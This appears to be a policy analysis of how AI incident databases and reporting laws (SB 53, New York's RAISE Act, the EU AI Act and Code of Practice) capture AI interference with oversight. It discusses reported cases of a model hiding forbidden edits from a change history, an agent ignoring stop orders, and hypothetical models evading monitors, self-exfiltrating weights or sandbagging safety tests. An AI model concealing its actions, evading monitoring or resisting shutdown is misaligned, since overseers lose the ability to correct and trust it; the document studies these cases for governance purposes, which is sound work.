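CSET's first taxonomy for the AIID came somewhat closer to recording lost control. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* shows the taxonomy's labels for 100 incidents, including a field for causes within the AI system. For 16 incidents, annotators chose the cause "assurance", which applies when people could not adequately monitor or control a system during operation. The label covers systems that had no monitor as well as any that evaded one, so these 16 incidents are not a count of interference. The taxonomy's second edition has no equivalent field.

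### When people fail as overseers

In CSET's later report on how AI causes harm, the category "failures of human oversight" refers to mistakes by people. It is one of the report's six mechanisms of harm. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional: AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, where a working system does damage because it doesn't suit its setting.

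One example of failed oversight involves an English test for people seeking to live in the United Kingdom. The testing organisation used voice recognition software to look for candidates who had sent someone else to take the test, and two employees had to agree before a result became invalid. The software flagged 97% of the recordings. That figure should have made the reviewers suspicious of the software, but they still classified more than half of the flagged tests as invalid, and the government cancelled visas on that basis. CSET suggests two likely reasons. People tend to treat a machine's output as more objective than it is (automation bias) and to stay close to the first answer they see (anchoring).

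Drivers of partly automated cars fail differently, because people are bad at watching passively for long periods. The car's design can make this worse. US investigators found many crashes in which the car handed control back to the driver less than one second before impact.

In both examples the overseers were unlikely to do their job well, but the system didn't hide its behaviour from them. The voice software's absurd results were plainly visible. With the hidden edits, by contrast, a diligent reviewer could have read the whole change history and found nothing wrong, because the model had kept the edits out of it. Better training and interfaces might help a reviewer who trusts software too much, but a reviewer with incomplete information needs a log that the agent can't alter.

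None of CSET's six mechanisms describes an AI system acting against its overseers. The intentional mechanisms all require human intent, so the hidden edits would probably count as an AI failure, which CSET defines as an error, a malfunction, a drop in performance or biased output. The category would then contain both a model that hid its edits and a sentencing tool that wrongly rated Black defendants as likely to reoffend.

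CSET's researchers derived the six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents in the database and checked them against a random sample of 200. Their report came out in October 2025, before most of the agent incidents discussed here. The researchers studied chains of events that ended in harm, so their method would tend to miss an agent that deceives its developer without doing damage, even if such deception were common.

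### Labels for cause and risk

Interference fits better in the MIT taxonomies. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2024) has one taxonomy for the causes of AI risks and another for their subject matter. The AI Incident Tracker applies both to the AIID's incidents.

The causal taxonomy has three fields: entity (human, AI or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). For the hidden edits, the entity is clearly AI, and the timing is before deployment if that includes internal testing. Intent is harder to classify because it depends on whether "intentional" refers to the conduct or to the harm. The model seems to have hidden the edits deliberately, but Anthropic believes it was trying to finish its user's task, and there is no sign that it meant to hurt anyone.

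The intent field is not very informative by itself. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that about half of the tracker's incidents are tagged as intentional, but many of these presumably involve people using AI to do harm. In the June 2026 data analysed by Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, 567 of the tracker's 1,498 incidents came under "malicious actors". An analyst looking for deliberate conduct by AI systems would have to combine the intent and entity fields, which the tracker's filters allow.

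Only 2% of the tracker's incidents are tagged as occurring before deployment. This figure is a poor measure of how often models misbehave in testing, because the AIID's editors by default exclude errors that stay in testing, and the public seldom hears about them.

The domain taxonomy sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. One domain, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", had 314 incidents in the June 2026 data. Interference with oversight fits most naturally in its subdomain "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The hidden edits fit there only roughly, because the model was apparently using forbidden means to pursue its user's goal. The subdomain also covers conduct unrelated to oversight. It might include a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work, although the agent acted openly and the maintainer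 was not supervising it.

Sidhu and colleagues call the domain taxonomy harm-oriented, but Mylius (2025), who built the tool behind the tracker, describes it in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* as covering types of risk rather than types of harm. Mylius is surely right about the goal-conflict subdomain, since a conflict of goals describes a system, not what happened to anyone.

The label also doesn't show how serious an incident was. An agent that hid a trivial edit and an agent that disabled the alarms in a hospital could both receive it. In separate work, the research group MIT FutureTech asked experts how severe the harm from each of the 24 risk subdomains was likely to be between 2025 and 2030. For each subdomain, the experts divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. A single subdomain can therefore have some probability at every level, and an analyst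 who wants to know how serious a particular incident was has to look at a different field.

### Severity from negligible to catastrophic

Mylius added a severity scale to the tracker because the domain taxonomy had no categories for harms such as deaths, lost money and damaged property. The scale rated ten types of harm based on CSET's categories, with measurable criteria where possible. The MIT AI Risk Initiative numbers the grades from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic. For example, the AIID's Incident 3, which concerns the Boeing 737 Max, has a grade of 4 for direct physical harm in the data that Giudici and colleagues used. Hoffmann and Frase put the death toll from the aircraft's two crashes at 346.

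The hidden edits would probably receive these grades:

| Type of harm | What the record of the hidden edits contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | No injury | 1 |
| Damage to infrastructure | No disruption | 1 |
| Damage to property | Unauthorised changes to files, but no reported damage | 1 |
| Financial loss | No reported loss beyond the time staff spent investigating | 1 |
| Environmental damage | None | 1 |
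| Toxic or malicious content | A misleading change history, but nothing abusive or aimed at the public | 1 |
| Differential treatment | None | 1 |
| Human or civil rights | No reported violation | 1 |
| Harm to democratic norms | None | 1 |
| Privacy infringement | No sign that the files held personal data | 1 |

A generous grader might give a 2 for property, because the model changed files without permission, or a 2 for content, because the history was misleading. A higher grade would be hard to justify. The concealment is the most worrying part of the event, but it adds almost nothing to any of the ten grades.

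The scale has since grown to 13 categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. The additions are psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. It is doubtful that a grader would apply epistemic harm to one company's private records, even though a developer with an incomplete change history has false beliefs about its own software. If a grader did, the harm would still be small because Anthropic discovered the edits.

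The lowest grade, "negligible", is also ambiguous because it includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. A 1 for financial loss may therefore mean a small loss or no reported loss. Most ratings appear to be 1s. For direct financial harm, Giudici and colleagues found 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents at grade 1 and ten at grade 5.

Ratings for environmental harm are even more lopsided. Giudici and colleagues calculated an index of how unevenly the incidents are spread over the five grades. By their formula, the index would be about 0.462 if every incident had the same grade, and for environmental harm it is 0.461. The category also scores lowest on their measure of how far ratings lean towards the severe end, so nearly all the incidents must have the lowest grade. This is unsurprising, as few AI incidents pollute anything. As a result, a record of the hidden edits would look much like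 the record of an ordinary incident in most categories, and would differ only in having no high grade in any category.

The tracker can also count harm that a report doesn't state, because it separately rates direct harm, indirect harm that follows from it, and harm inferred from the description of the incident. For financial harm, inferred ratings tend to be more severe than direct ones. A grader could therefore infer that the hidden edits might have caused costly faults. However, this would be a guess about the quality of the code, and it would be the same if the model had made the edits openly.

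The tool's two-step process makes it harder for deception to influence the severity grade. In Mylius's description, a language model first summarises the incident, identifies the reported harms and assigns the risk labels. A second request to the model then rates the severity of those harms, using only the structured information about them. Mylius left out the commentary in the original reports because it had contributed to misclassifications. This is sensible if the aim is to stop dramatic reporting from inflating the grade for a minor injury. But the second step can't take deception into account unless the model listed it as a harm in the first.

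Grades cannot be added up across types either. Mylius does not claim that a 3 for privacy is equivalent to a 3 for physical harm, and the tracker's charts summarise an incident by its highest grade in any category. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, when they used MIT's harm categories and a five-level scale to decide which incidents need an international response. Two of their ten test incidents, one involving sexualised deepfakes and the other psychological harm to chatbot users, reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, although regulators had clearly treated the harm as severe. Likewise, an incident in which an agent did slight harm of five types would be graded only by the worst of them.

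Gomez and colleagues had a severity scale based on damage, but they did not rely on it for loss of developer control. Instead, they put loss of control on a short list of conditions that call for escalation whether or not anyone has confirmed harm, along with help in making weapons of mass destruction and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Their test involved only ten incidents and many judgement calls, so it is better evidence of a gap in the scale than of how well the list works. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, also name loss of control as one of the areas where poor definitions are an obstacle.

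A grade of 1 is defensible for the hidden edits, because they did no reported damage and a 4 would put them level with a plane crash. Measurable criteria also help prevent graders from giving high grades to whatever sounds most alarming. These are good reasons to keep the scale as a measure of damage, but its grades are a poor guide to whether AI systems are becoming harder to control. If a database holds 100 incidents whose highest grades average 3, and its editors add 100 deceptions that did no damage and are graded 1, the average falls to 2. Incidents then appear to be becoming less serious even as deception becomes more common.

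### How far two reviewers agreed

Language models assign the tracker's grades, so the MIT AI Risk Initiative wanted to know whether models grade as consistently as people do. In a pilot it reported in June 2026, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently assessed ten incidents using only the incident reports. Each rated the severity of ten types of harm per incident, giving 100 pairs of ratings. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.31, which is "fair" by a common convention. They agreed more when assigning incidents to the EU AI Act's risk levels, with a kappa of 0.56, or "moderate".

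Weighted kappa compares how much two people disagree with how much they would disagree by chance:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The version in the pilot squares the distance between the two ratings, so a disagreement between 1 and 2 counts as 1, and one between 1 and 4 counts as 9.

A low kappa does not necessarily mean that the reviewers disagreed most of the time. For example, two reviewers might each give 90 ratings of 1 and ten ratings of 2, with both choosing 1 in 84 cases and both choosing 2 in four. They would agree in 88 cases out of 100 and never be more than one grade apart. With that many 1s, chance alone would produce 18 disagreements. They had 12, so kappa is 1 − 12/18, or about 0.33. The real ratings were surely more varied than this, but if 1s were as common in the pilot as they are in the tracker's data, a kappa of 0.31 is compatible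 with frequent exact agreement. It suggests that the reviewers often disagreed about which harms deserved more than a 1, which is the most important decision.

The 100 ratings come from only ten incidents, and a reviewer who misreads one report may get several of its ratings wrong, so the ratings carry less information than 100 independent ones would. Because only two people rated the incidents, one can't tell whether the scale is unclear or they happened to read it differently. The Initiative chose one incident from each of the seven risk domains and a second from each of the three largest. Only two incidents came from the domain on system safety and failures, which is too few to show how people grade interference even if both had involved it.

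Several models agreed with the reviewers' final labels at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This supports using models to save time, but the reviewers' agreement was only 0.31, which is a modest standard. Mylius had earlier estimated from spot checks that around 20% of incidents might have severity ratings one or two points away from what a human would give.

Reviewers might agree more closely about a deception that caused no damage, since both could enter 1 for every type of harm. A larger study could therefore find the scale highly reliable for such events, even though the scores would give almost no information about them. The reviewers would disagree again once they tried to grade what the deception might have led to.

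### Whether lost control is itself a harm

Interference would not need a separate scale if losing control of an AI system were already a harm. A severity scale could then include it alongside privacy and property. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. People and organisations can suffer harm that has no material effect.
2. Those responsible for an AI system have an interest in being able to observe, correct and stop it.
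3. Successful interference sets back this interest as soon as it happens.
4. A significant setback to such an interest is a harm to the people who hold it.
5. Therefore, successful interference harms a system's overseers even if nothing else goes wrong.

CSET's framework already includes immaterial harm in its definition of intangible harm. Overseers also clearly have an interest in control. Yue needed to be able to stop an agent that was working on her email, and a developer needs to know what its model did before deciding whether to release it.

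Interference sets back that interest in some cases but not others. Yue couldn't stop her agent until she reached the computer, and Anthropic lost part of its change history until it found the edits. But when a model tries and fails to get around a restriction, its overseers keep all the control they had, so the argument doesn't cover failed attempts, however worrying they may be.

The main dispute is over whether a setback to control is a harm or only a cause of harm. Sceptics, who see it only as a cause, hold that people value oversight for what it prevents. If a smoke alarm stops working and there is no fire, the people in the building were in more danger than they realised, but they were not harmed. If there is a fire, the harm is the burns and the ruined furniture, and adding the broken alarm as a further injury would be double counting. Sceptics can also point out that existing schemes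 have categories for danger without damage, such as CSET's harm issues and the OECD's hazards.

The best reply is that the schemes don't apply this reasoning consistently. Hoffmann and Frase's framework and MIT's scale both treat an infringement of privacy as a harm. If someone steals a patient's medical records, an annotator can record the theft before any blackmail or fraud occurs, even though preventing such things is a large part of why people value privacy. Money is an even clearer case, because it is useful only for what people can do with it, yet financial loss counts as tangible harm whatever the victim would have bought. So losing something can be a harm even when that thing is only a means to something else.

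The case for Yue seems stronger than the case for Anthropic, because privacy protects a person's dignity, while a company's access to its own logs does not. But in CSET's framework, Hoffmann and Frase also count companies as entities that can suffer harm, and their examples of intangible harm include intellectual property theft and damage to a company's reputation. If a company is harmed when someone copies its designs, it could presumably also be harmed when a model hides changes to the company's software.

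CSET recognised privacy violations as harms but left them out of its labels for the AIID. Overseers' loss of control would be at least as hard to assess, because annotators would need to know what the overseers could do before and after the event, and news reports rarely include this information. Annotators would also need a threshold to avoid counting every broken log file as a harm.

On balance, database maintainers can reasonably treat successful interference as an intangible harm, at least when a particular person or organisation lost control that it had been relying on. Adding it to a damage scale would still leave two problems. A failed attempt to disable a monitor would remain at grade 1, although it may reveal more about a model than a successful attempt to hide a typing error. And if graders judged lost control by its consequences, as they do most other harms, a brief and harmless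 loss would stay near the bottom too. A separate grade for control would avoid the second problem, because graders could record how much control people lost without deciding how much harm that did.

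## Legal duties to report interference before damage occurs

Companies with a legal duty to report AI incidents must follow the wording of the law, while the editors of an incident database can add a grade for lost control whenever they choose. Most laws on AI incidents define them by injury or damage. The main exception is California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026 and requires AI developers to report certain deceptions by their own models even if the deception harms nobody.

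The duty falls on frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" that they must report:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or exfiltration (copying out) of them, that results in death or bodily injury.
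2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Losing control of a model is therefore not reportable in itself. If a model found an unsecured connection, copied itself to an outside server and ran there for a month without deceiving or injuring anyone, its developer would probably not have to report it. A lawyer might argue that this was an incident of the second kind, because the statute counts intangible property and the weights of a leading model could be worth more than $1 billion. But the developer would still have its own copy, and the statute excludes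 any fall in the value of the company's shares.

SB 53's whistleblower protections, now California *Labor Code section 1107*, contain a second version of the definition. In this version, the first kind also covers exfiltration that results in "damage to, or loss of, property", and all four kinds apply to foundation models of any size. The broader wording helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't extend the developer's duty to report.

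Legislators added at least some of the injury requirements to answer the bill's opponents. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, amendments had limited "certain categories" of incident to those that actually result in harm. These were presumably the weights and loss-of-control categories, since both now mention death or bodily injury. The same round of amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

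### What counts as reportable deception

An incident has to meet all four elements to count as the fourth kind. The table applies them to the hidden edits and four invented cases, assuming that nobody is injured.

| Case | Deceptive technique | Against the developer | Outside a test designed to elicit it | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Reportable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview keeps forbidden edits out of a change history at Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |
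| An agent lies to a customer about its work, but the developer's logs are complete | Yes | No | Yes | Unlikely | No |
| A model openly keeps working after its developer orders it to stop | No | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No |
| A model evades a monitor in a test built to see whether it would | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly | No |
| A model deliberately fails its developer's test of bioweapons knowledge, so the developer prepares to release it with weak safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |

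SB 53 doesn't define "deceptive techniques". The phrase "to subvert" suggests that the deception must have a purpose, which would exclude an honest mistake in a status report. It also suggests that a failed attempt can count, because the model only has to use the technique, whether or not it succeeds. This is an advantage over the damage scales, which give a failed attempt the lowest grade.

The requirement of deception excludes open disobedience. If Summer Yue's email agent had been a developer's own system and had ignored the developer's orders to stop, the developer would have had nothing to report unless someone was physically hurt. This is partly reasonable, because a developer can see open disobedience and respond to it. But a developer who sees a problem may still be unable to stop it, as Yue found. A model that openly resists shutdown could be harder to control than one that hides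 a minor edit, yet only the hidden edit could fall under the fourth kind.

The requirement that the deception be "against the frontier developer" excludes most lies to users. It also excludes deception of a business that runs the model under its own supervision. For example, a bank's AI agent might falsify the records the bank uses to check the agent's work without affecting the developer's controls or monitoring. The bank would lose oversight of the agent, but neither company would have to report this to California. Yet the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

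Oversight by a developer's own staff is a simpler case. Anthropic's permission settings are plainly a control, and a change history that staff use to review code is arguably a form of monitoring, so the hidden edits meet this element.

The exclusion for tests covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior". It wouldn't apply to the estimation question that an earlier version of Mythos Preview answered by a prohibited method, because that test wasn't about honesty. It also wouldn't apply to ordinary work inside the company, and California's reporting form has to include whether an incident involved internal use.

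Without such an exclusion, developers that tested hardest for deception would have the most to report, which would discourage testing. But the exclusion also exempts some revealing results. If a model evades a monitor in a deliberately provocative test by a method that would also work in real use, the developer has learned something important about its safeguards, but the fourth kind doesn't require it to tell the state.

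### A forecast of catastrophe

The last element is the hardest to meet. California Legislature defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. The outcome has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

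- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A report under the fourth kind therefore requires a forecast of enormous damage, but no actual damage. A deception that revealed a serious danger to 40 people would not qualify. Neither would one that revealed a tendency to commit many small thefts, even if they could total $2 billion, because no single incident would pass the threshold.

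The forecast can also be read in two ways. The first requires the deception itself to have made a catastrophe more likely. The hidden edits would almost certainly fail that test, since a gap in one project's change history endangers very few people. The second requires the deception only to provide evidence that the risk was higher than the developer had thought, which fits the word "demonstrates" better. A model that hides its rule-breaking might well be more dangerous than its developer had assumed, whatever the files contained.

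Even on that reading, the increase has to be material, and the statute gives no baseline or minimum. Suppose a developer had put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 and raised its estimate to 1 in 20,000 after discovering a deception. The estimated risk would be five times higher but still small, and careful lawyers could disagree about whether the developer had to report the deception. For the hidden edits, Anthropic could point out that such concealment was very rare and that it found no clear case in the final model.

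SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that defines thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer's own framework would be a reasonable baseline for deciding which incidents to report. An incident would be a strong candidate if it moved a model over one of those thresholds or showed that a safeguard the framework relied on didn't work. But the statute doesn't adopt this test, so the developer makes the first judgement itself.

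The developer then has 15 days from "discovering" the incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, face a penalty for failing to report, of up to $1 million per violation.

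SB 53 gives the state another way to learn about interference. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer could describe the hidden edits in these summaries without deciding whether they were a critical safety incident. However, the summaries need not list individual events, so the state couldn't rely on them to count cases of interference.

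### New York before and after amendment

New York's legislature first passed a broader definition. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, a "safety incident" included any of these events if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a frontier model autonomously behaving in a way that no user had requested
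- theft, accidental release, unauthorised access to or "escape" of a model's weights
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues correctly describe this version as tied to thresholds of critical harm, but the harm didn't have to happen. Evidence of increased risk was enough, as in California's fourth kind.

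The difference lies in the conduct that could provide that evidence. A model that openly refused to shut down would have qualified even without deception, because it would have been behaving autonomously without a user's request. A model that copied its own weights to another server would have qualified even if no one was injured. Both cases would still have needed a link to a possible catastrophe, but they would have passed the first step, which they fail in California. The definition also didn't exclude provoked behaviour, although a model that did only what testers asked wouldn't have met the first item.

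The definition's breadth made it vague. Models working as agents constantly do things nobody specifically requested, such as installing a missing software package. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature.

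The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced the state's definition of a reportable incident with California's four kinds of incident, almost word for word. Loss of control or an escape of model weights now counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The amendment also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

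New York did keep its shorter deadline of 72 hours, which can start when a developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days run from discovery of the incident, so a developer could argue that the period doesn't start until it has finished a long internal inquiry into whether its model was deceptive. New York's wording makes such a delay harder to defend, but it doesn't help if nobody notices the conduct, as in the two cases that OpenAI took months to discover.

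### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of California's fourth kind. Article 3(49), which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
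- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is close to the OECD's definition of a serious incident, and it excludes near misses. The third item is the only one that an AI system could meet without injuring anyone or damaging anything, but concealment would rarely be the reason it did. If a recruitment system rejected applicants because of their ethnicity, the discrimination would make the incident serious whether or not the system hid it from the employer.

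Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to report incidents that meet the definition to a national authority. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, they must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, within ten days if someone has died, and within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Before telling the authority, they must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. That rule would be valuable in a case of deception, where the evidence may be in logs or in a model version that the company plans to replace, but it applies only after a serious incident has occurred.

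The Act creates no duty to report anything less, and it doesn't define the plain term "incident", according to the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025). Article 73 wouldn't cover the hidden edits in any case, because they happened during a developer's internal testing and not in a high-risk system on the European market. This design is in some tension with one of the duty's aims, detecting risks early, which the Commission lists in its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025).

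### Self-exfiltration in the EU Code of Practice

A separate duty covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires their providers to track, document and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) In its Commitment 9, the deadlines depend on the outcome:

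| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

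The Code names self-exfiltration, and its glossary defines the term broadly enough to include a model that gains access to its own weights in secure storage, even if it doesn't move them. The five-day category has no counterpart in Article 73.

It is less clear whether a company must report self-exfiltration that does no further harm. The deadline table suggests that it must, since a five-day deadline for reporting a breach would make little sense if the duty arose only after a death or a large loss. But Commitment 9 applies to "serious incidents", and under the glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. The Act's definition, in Article 3(49), doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. On a strict reading, a company would have to report a breach only if it caused one of the four harms listed there, such as serious harm to property. The first reading fits the Code's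 evident purpose better, but a company could use the second to argue that it need not report.

The Code's reporting requirements cover concealment less well. The glossary defines deception broadly enough to include a model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, but Commitment 9 doesn't list deception as a reportable outcome. The incident involving OpenAI's agents and a German wiki wasn't reportable for the same reason.

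A report about a serious incident can still reveal interference. Companies have to analyse the incident's root cause, including any "circumventions" of their safeguards, and describe related patterns, such as data on near misses. If a model's deception contributed to a death, regulators should learn about the deception and about earlier occasions when it did no damage. The Commission's reporting form of November 2025 covers the same items, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. These reports would help investigators reconstruct what went wrong, but regulators can't use them to spot a rise in deception before the first serious incident.

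### What applies in December 2026

The EU postponed many of its AI rules in 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The law moved the obligations for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for those covered by existing product laws to 2 August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The copy of Article 73 on artificialintelligenceact.eu still has a starting date of 2 August 2026, but the article applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect before the other rules for those systems begin.

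The EU's rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. New models had to comply from 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Interference that is reportable without injury or damage |
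|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Deception of the developer that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | The same |
| EU, Article 73 | Main high-risk rules postponed to 2027 and 2028 | None, unless it infringes a fundamental-rights obligation |
| EU, Article 55 and the Code | In force and enforceable, though the Code is voluntary | Arguably self-exfiltration and other serious cybersecurity breaches |

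As of December 2026, SB 53's fourth kind of critical safety incident creates the only clear legal duty among these to report a model's deception before it does damage. Official records don't yet show how often developers have reported incidents under it, because individual reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to start producing annual summaries until 1 January 2027. The lack of an official figure isn't evidence that developers have had nothing to report.

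The summaries may not settle the question either. They will be anonymised and aggregated, and California law doesn't require the office to count each kind of incident separately, so a total of three could mean three deceptions or three deaths. New York's reports will also be confidential, and its first summary is due in 2028. If either office published separate totals for the four kinds of incident, readers could at least tell whether developers were reporting deception, without learning which company was involved.

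Until then, the public has to rely on what developers choose to publish, such as Anthropic's disclosure of the hidden edits. SB 53 does require large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model, which they can do in a system card. But it doesn't require them to describe a cover-up that they consider too minor to affect those assessments.

### A stress test of the triggers

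Gomez and colleagues tried to find out whether rules of this kind would pick up the incidents that matter. They built a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, choosing its criteria from 27 candidates found in AI laws, incident databases and other industries. An incident goes through eight criteria in order:

1. **Causation:** whether AI contributed to the incident.
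2. **Scope:** whether existing law excludes it, for example because it is military.
3. **Immediate escalation:** whether it involves help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, exfiltration of model weights, or loss of developer control.
4. **Pattern:** whether it shares a root cause with other recent incidents, in which case assessors consider them together.
5. **Harm:** whether harm of a recognised type has occurred and reached one of the top two of five severity levels.
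6. **Spread:** whether containing it requires international coordination.
7. **Irreversibility:** whether permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. **Near miss:** whether a narrowly avoided incident revealed a weakness that other systems or countries share.

The three possible outcomes are "escalate", if countries need to coordinate a response; "alert", if they should share information or offer support; and "discard", if no international response is needed. The third criterion leads directly to "escalate", whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues modelled this criterion on public-health rules that require countries to report certain diseases from the first case.

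They then worked through ten incidents, asking at which step each would have triggered a response and what evidence was available at the time. They also changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change. Five incidents ended in "escalate", two in "alert" and three in "discard". The procedure worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign. It worked less well for harm that builds up from many small events.

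The test provides little evidence about interference with oversight. Gomez and colleagues assigned only one incident to loss of control, the coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer, and the outcome for that incident was "alert". None of the ten incidents involved a model evading its developer, so the condition on loss of developer control was not tested on the type of case it was written for. An assessor would still have to decide how much control a developer must lose, and for how long, before the condition applies.

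Their review of existing laws found that the EU AI Act and SB 53 mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed, with a partial exception for fundamental rights in the EU. SB 53's clause on deception is the only trigger they found that clearly doesn't require confirmed harm. For exfiltrated weights, they quote SB 53's whistleblower definition, which includes property damage. But the law's reporting duty for exfiltrated weights covers only death and bodily injury, so the gap is wider than they describe.

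Waiting for harm before reporting is a particular problem when the developer can see the dangerous event but not its consequences. For example, a company may know that someone has copied its model's weights without ever learning what the copy was used for. Gomez and colleagues argue for reporting before harm when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm.

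Self-exfiltration could meet all three conditions, since a developer may have only hours to find the copy and may be unable to see the server it runs on. The hidden edits don't clearly meet any of them. Anthropic could examine both the conduct and its effects, and nothing suggests that severe harm was likely. The argument therefore supports urgent reports of escaped models better than urgent reports of every concealed action. Reporting routine concealment can be justified instead by what regulators learn from how often it happens.

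Gomez and colleagues also left intent out of their criteria, because people responding to an incident can rarely establish it in time. SB 53's fourth kind of incident depends on deception, which is hard to separate from intent. A developer that can inspect a model's internal activity may be able to establish deception, as Anthropic did, but 15 days might not be enough time. A reporting trigger based on what happened to the safeguard, such as a monitor that stopped receiving data because of the model's actions, would be quicker to apply.

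### Whether a report should wait for harm

Legislators had understandable reasons for preferring harm as the trigger for reporting. Legal certainty matters most when a company can be fined for failing to report. The company can usually establish whether an incident killed someone, but it may have to argue about whether a model's behaviour was deceptive. Hochul raised this kind of objection to the first RAISE Act.

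Requiring harm before a report is due also keeps the number of reports down. Anthropic put the rate of attempted bypasses by Mythos Preview below 0.01%, but at a rate just under that, ten million responses would still produce almost 1,000 attempts. A regulator with a small staff could miss a serious case among hundreds of trivial ones.

Harm-based definitions can be vague too, which weakens the argument from certainty. Gomez and colleagues point out that before a developer can apply the EU's rights category, it has to identify every relevant obligation and work out what a breach would look like in its own data. Some conduct is easy to verify from logs, such as a model reading its own weights from secure storage or switching off a monitor. The least certain part of California's fourth kind of incident is the forecast of catastrophe, which is based on harm. A threshold of 50 casualties is very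 hard to apply to a prediction, although it is easy to apply after an accident.

A law could create a clear reporting duty that does not depend on harm by listing specific acts, such as a model disabling its developer's monitoring, gaining access to its own weights, or continuing to operate after an authorised order to stop. The list would need exceptions for authorised tests and brief technical faults. Developers would still dispute some cases, but they would be arguing about what the model did, for which they have records, rather than how likely an unprecedented disaster was.

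The number of reports is a more serious problem, but a law can set later deadlines for minor events instead of excluding them. Developers could report the listed acts within days and send periodic totals for attempts that their safeguards stopped. The totals could go in California's existing quarterly summaries, and the EU Code already lets companies combine similar serious incidents in one report. Totals would also address a weakness that Gomez and colleagues found in SB 53, which has no provision for adding up related incidents.

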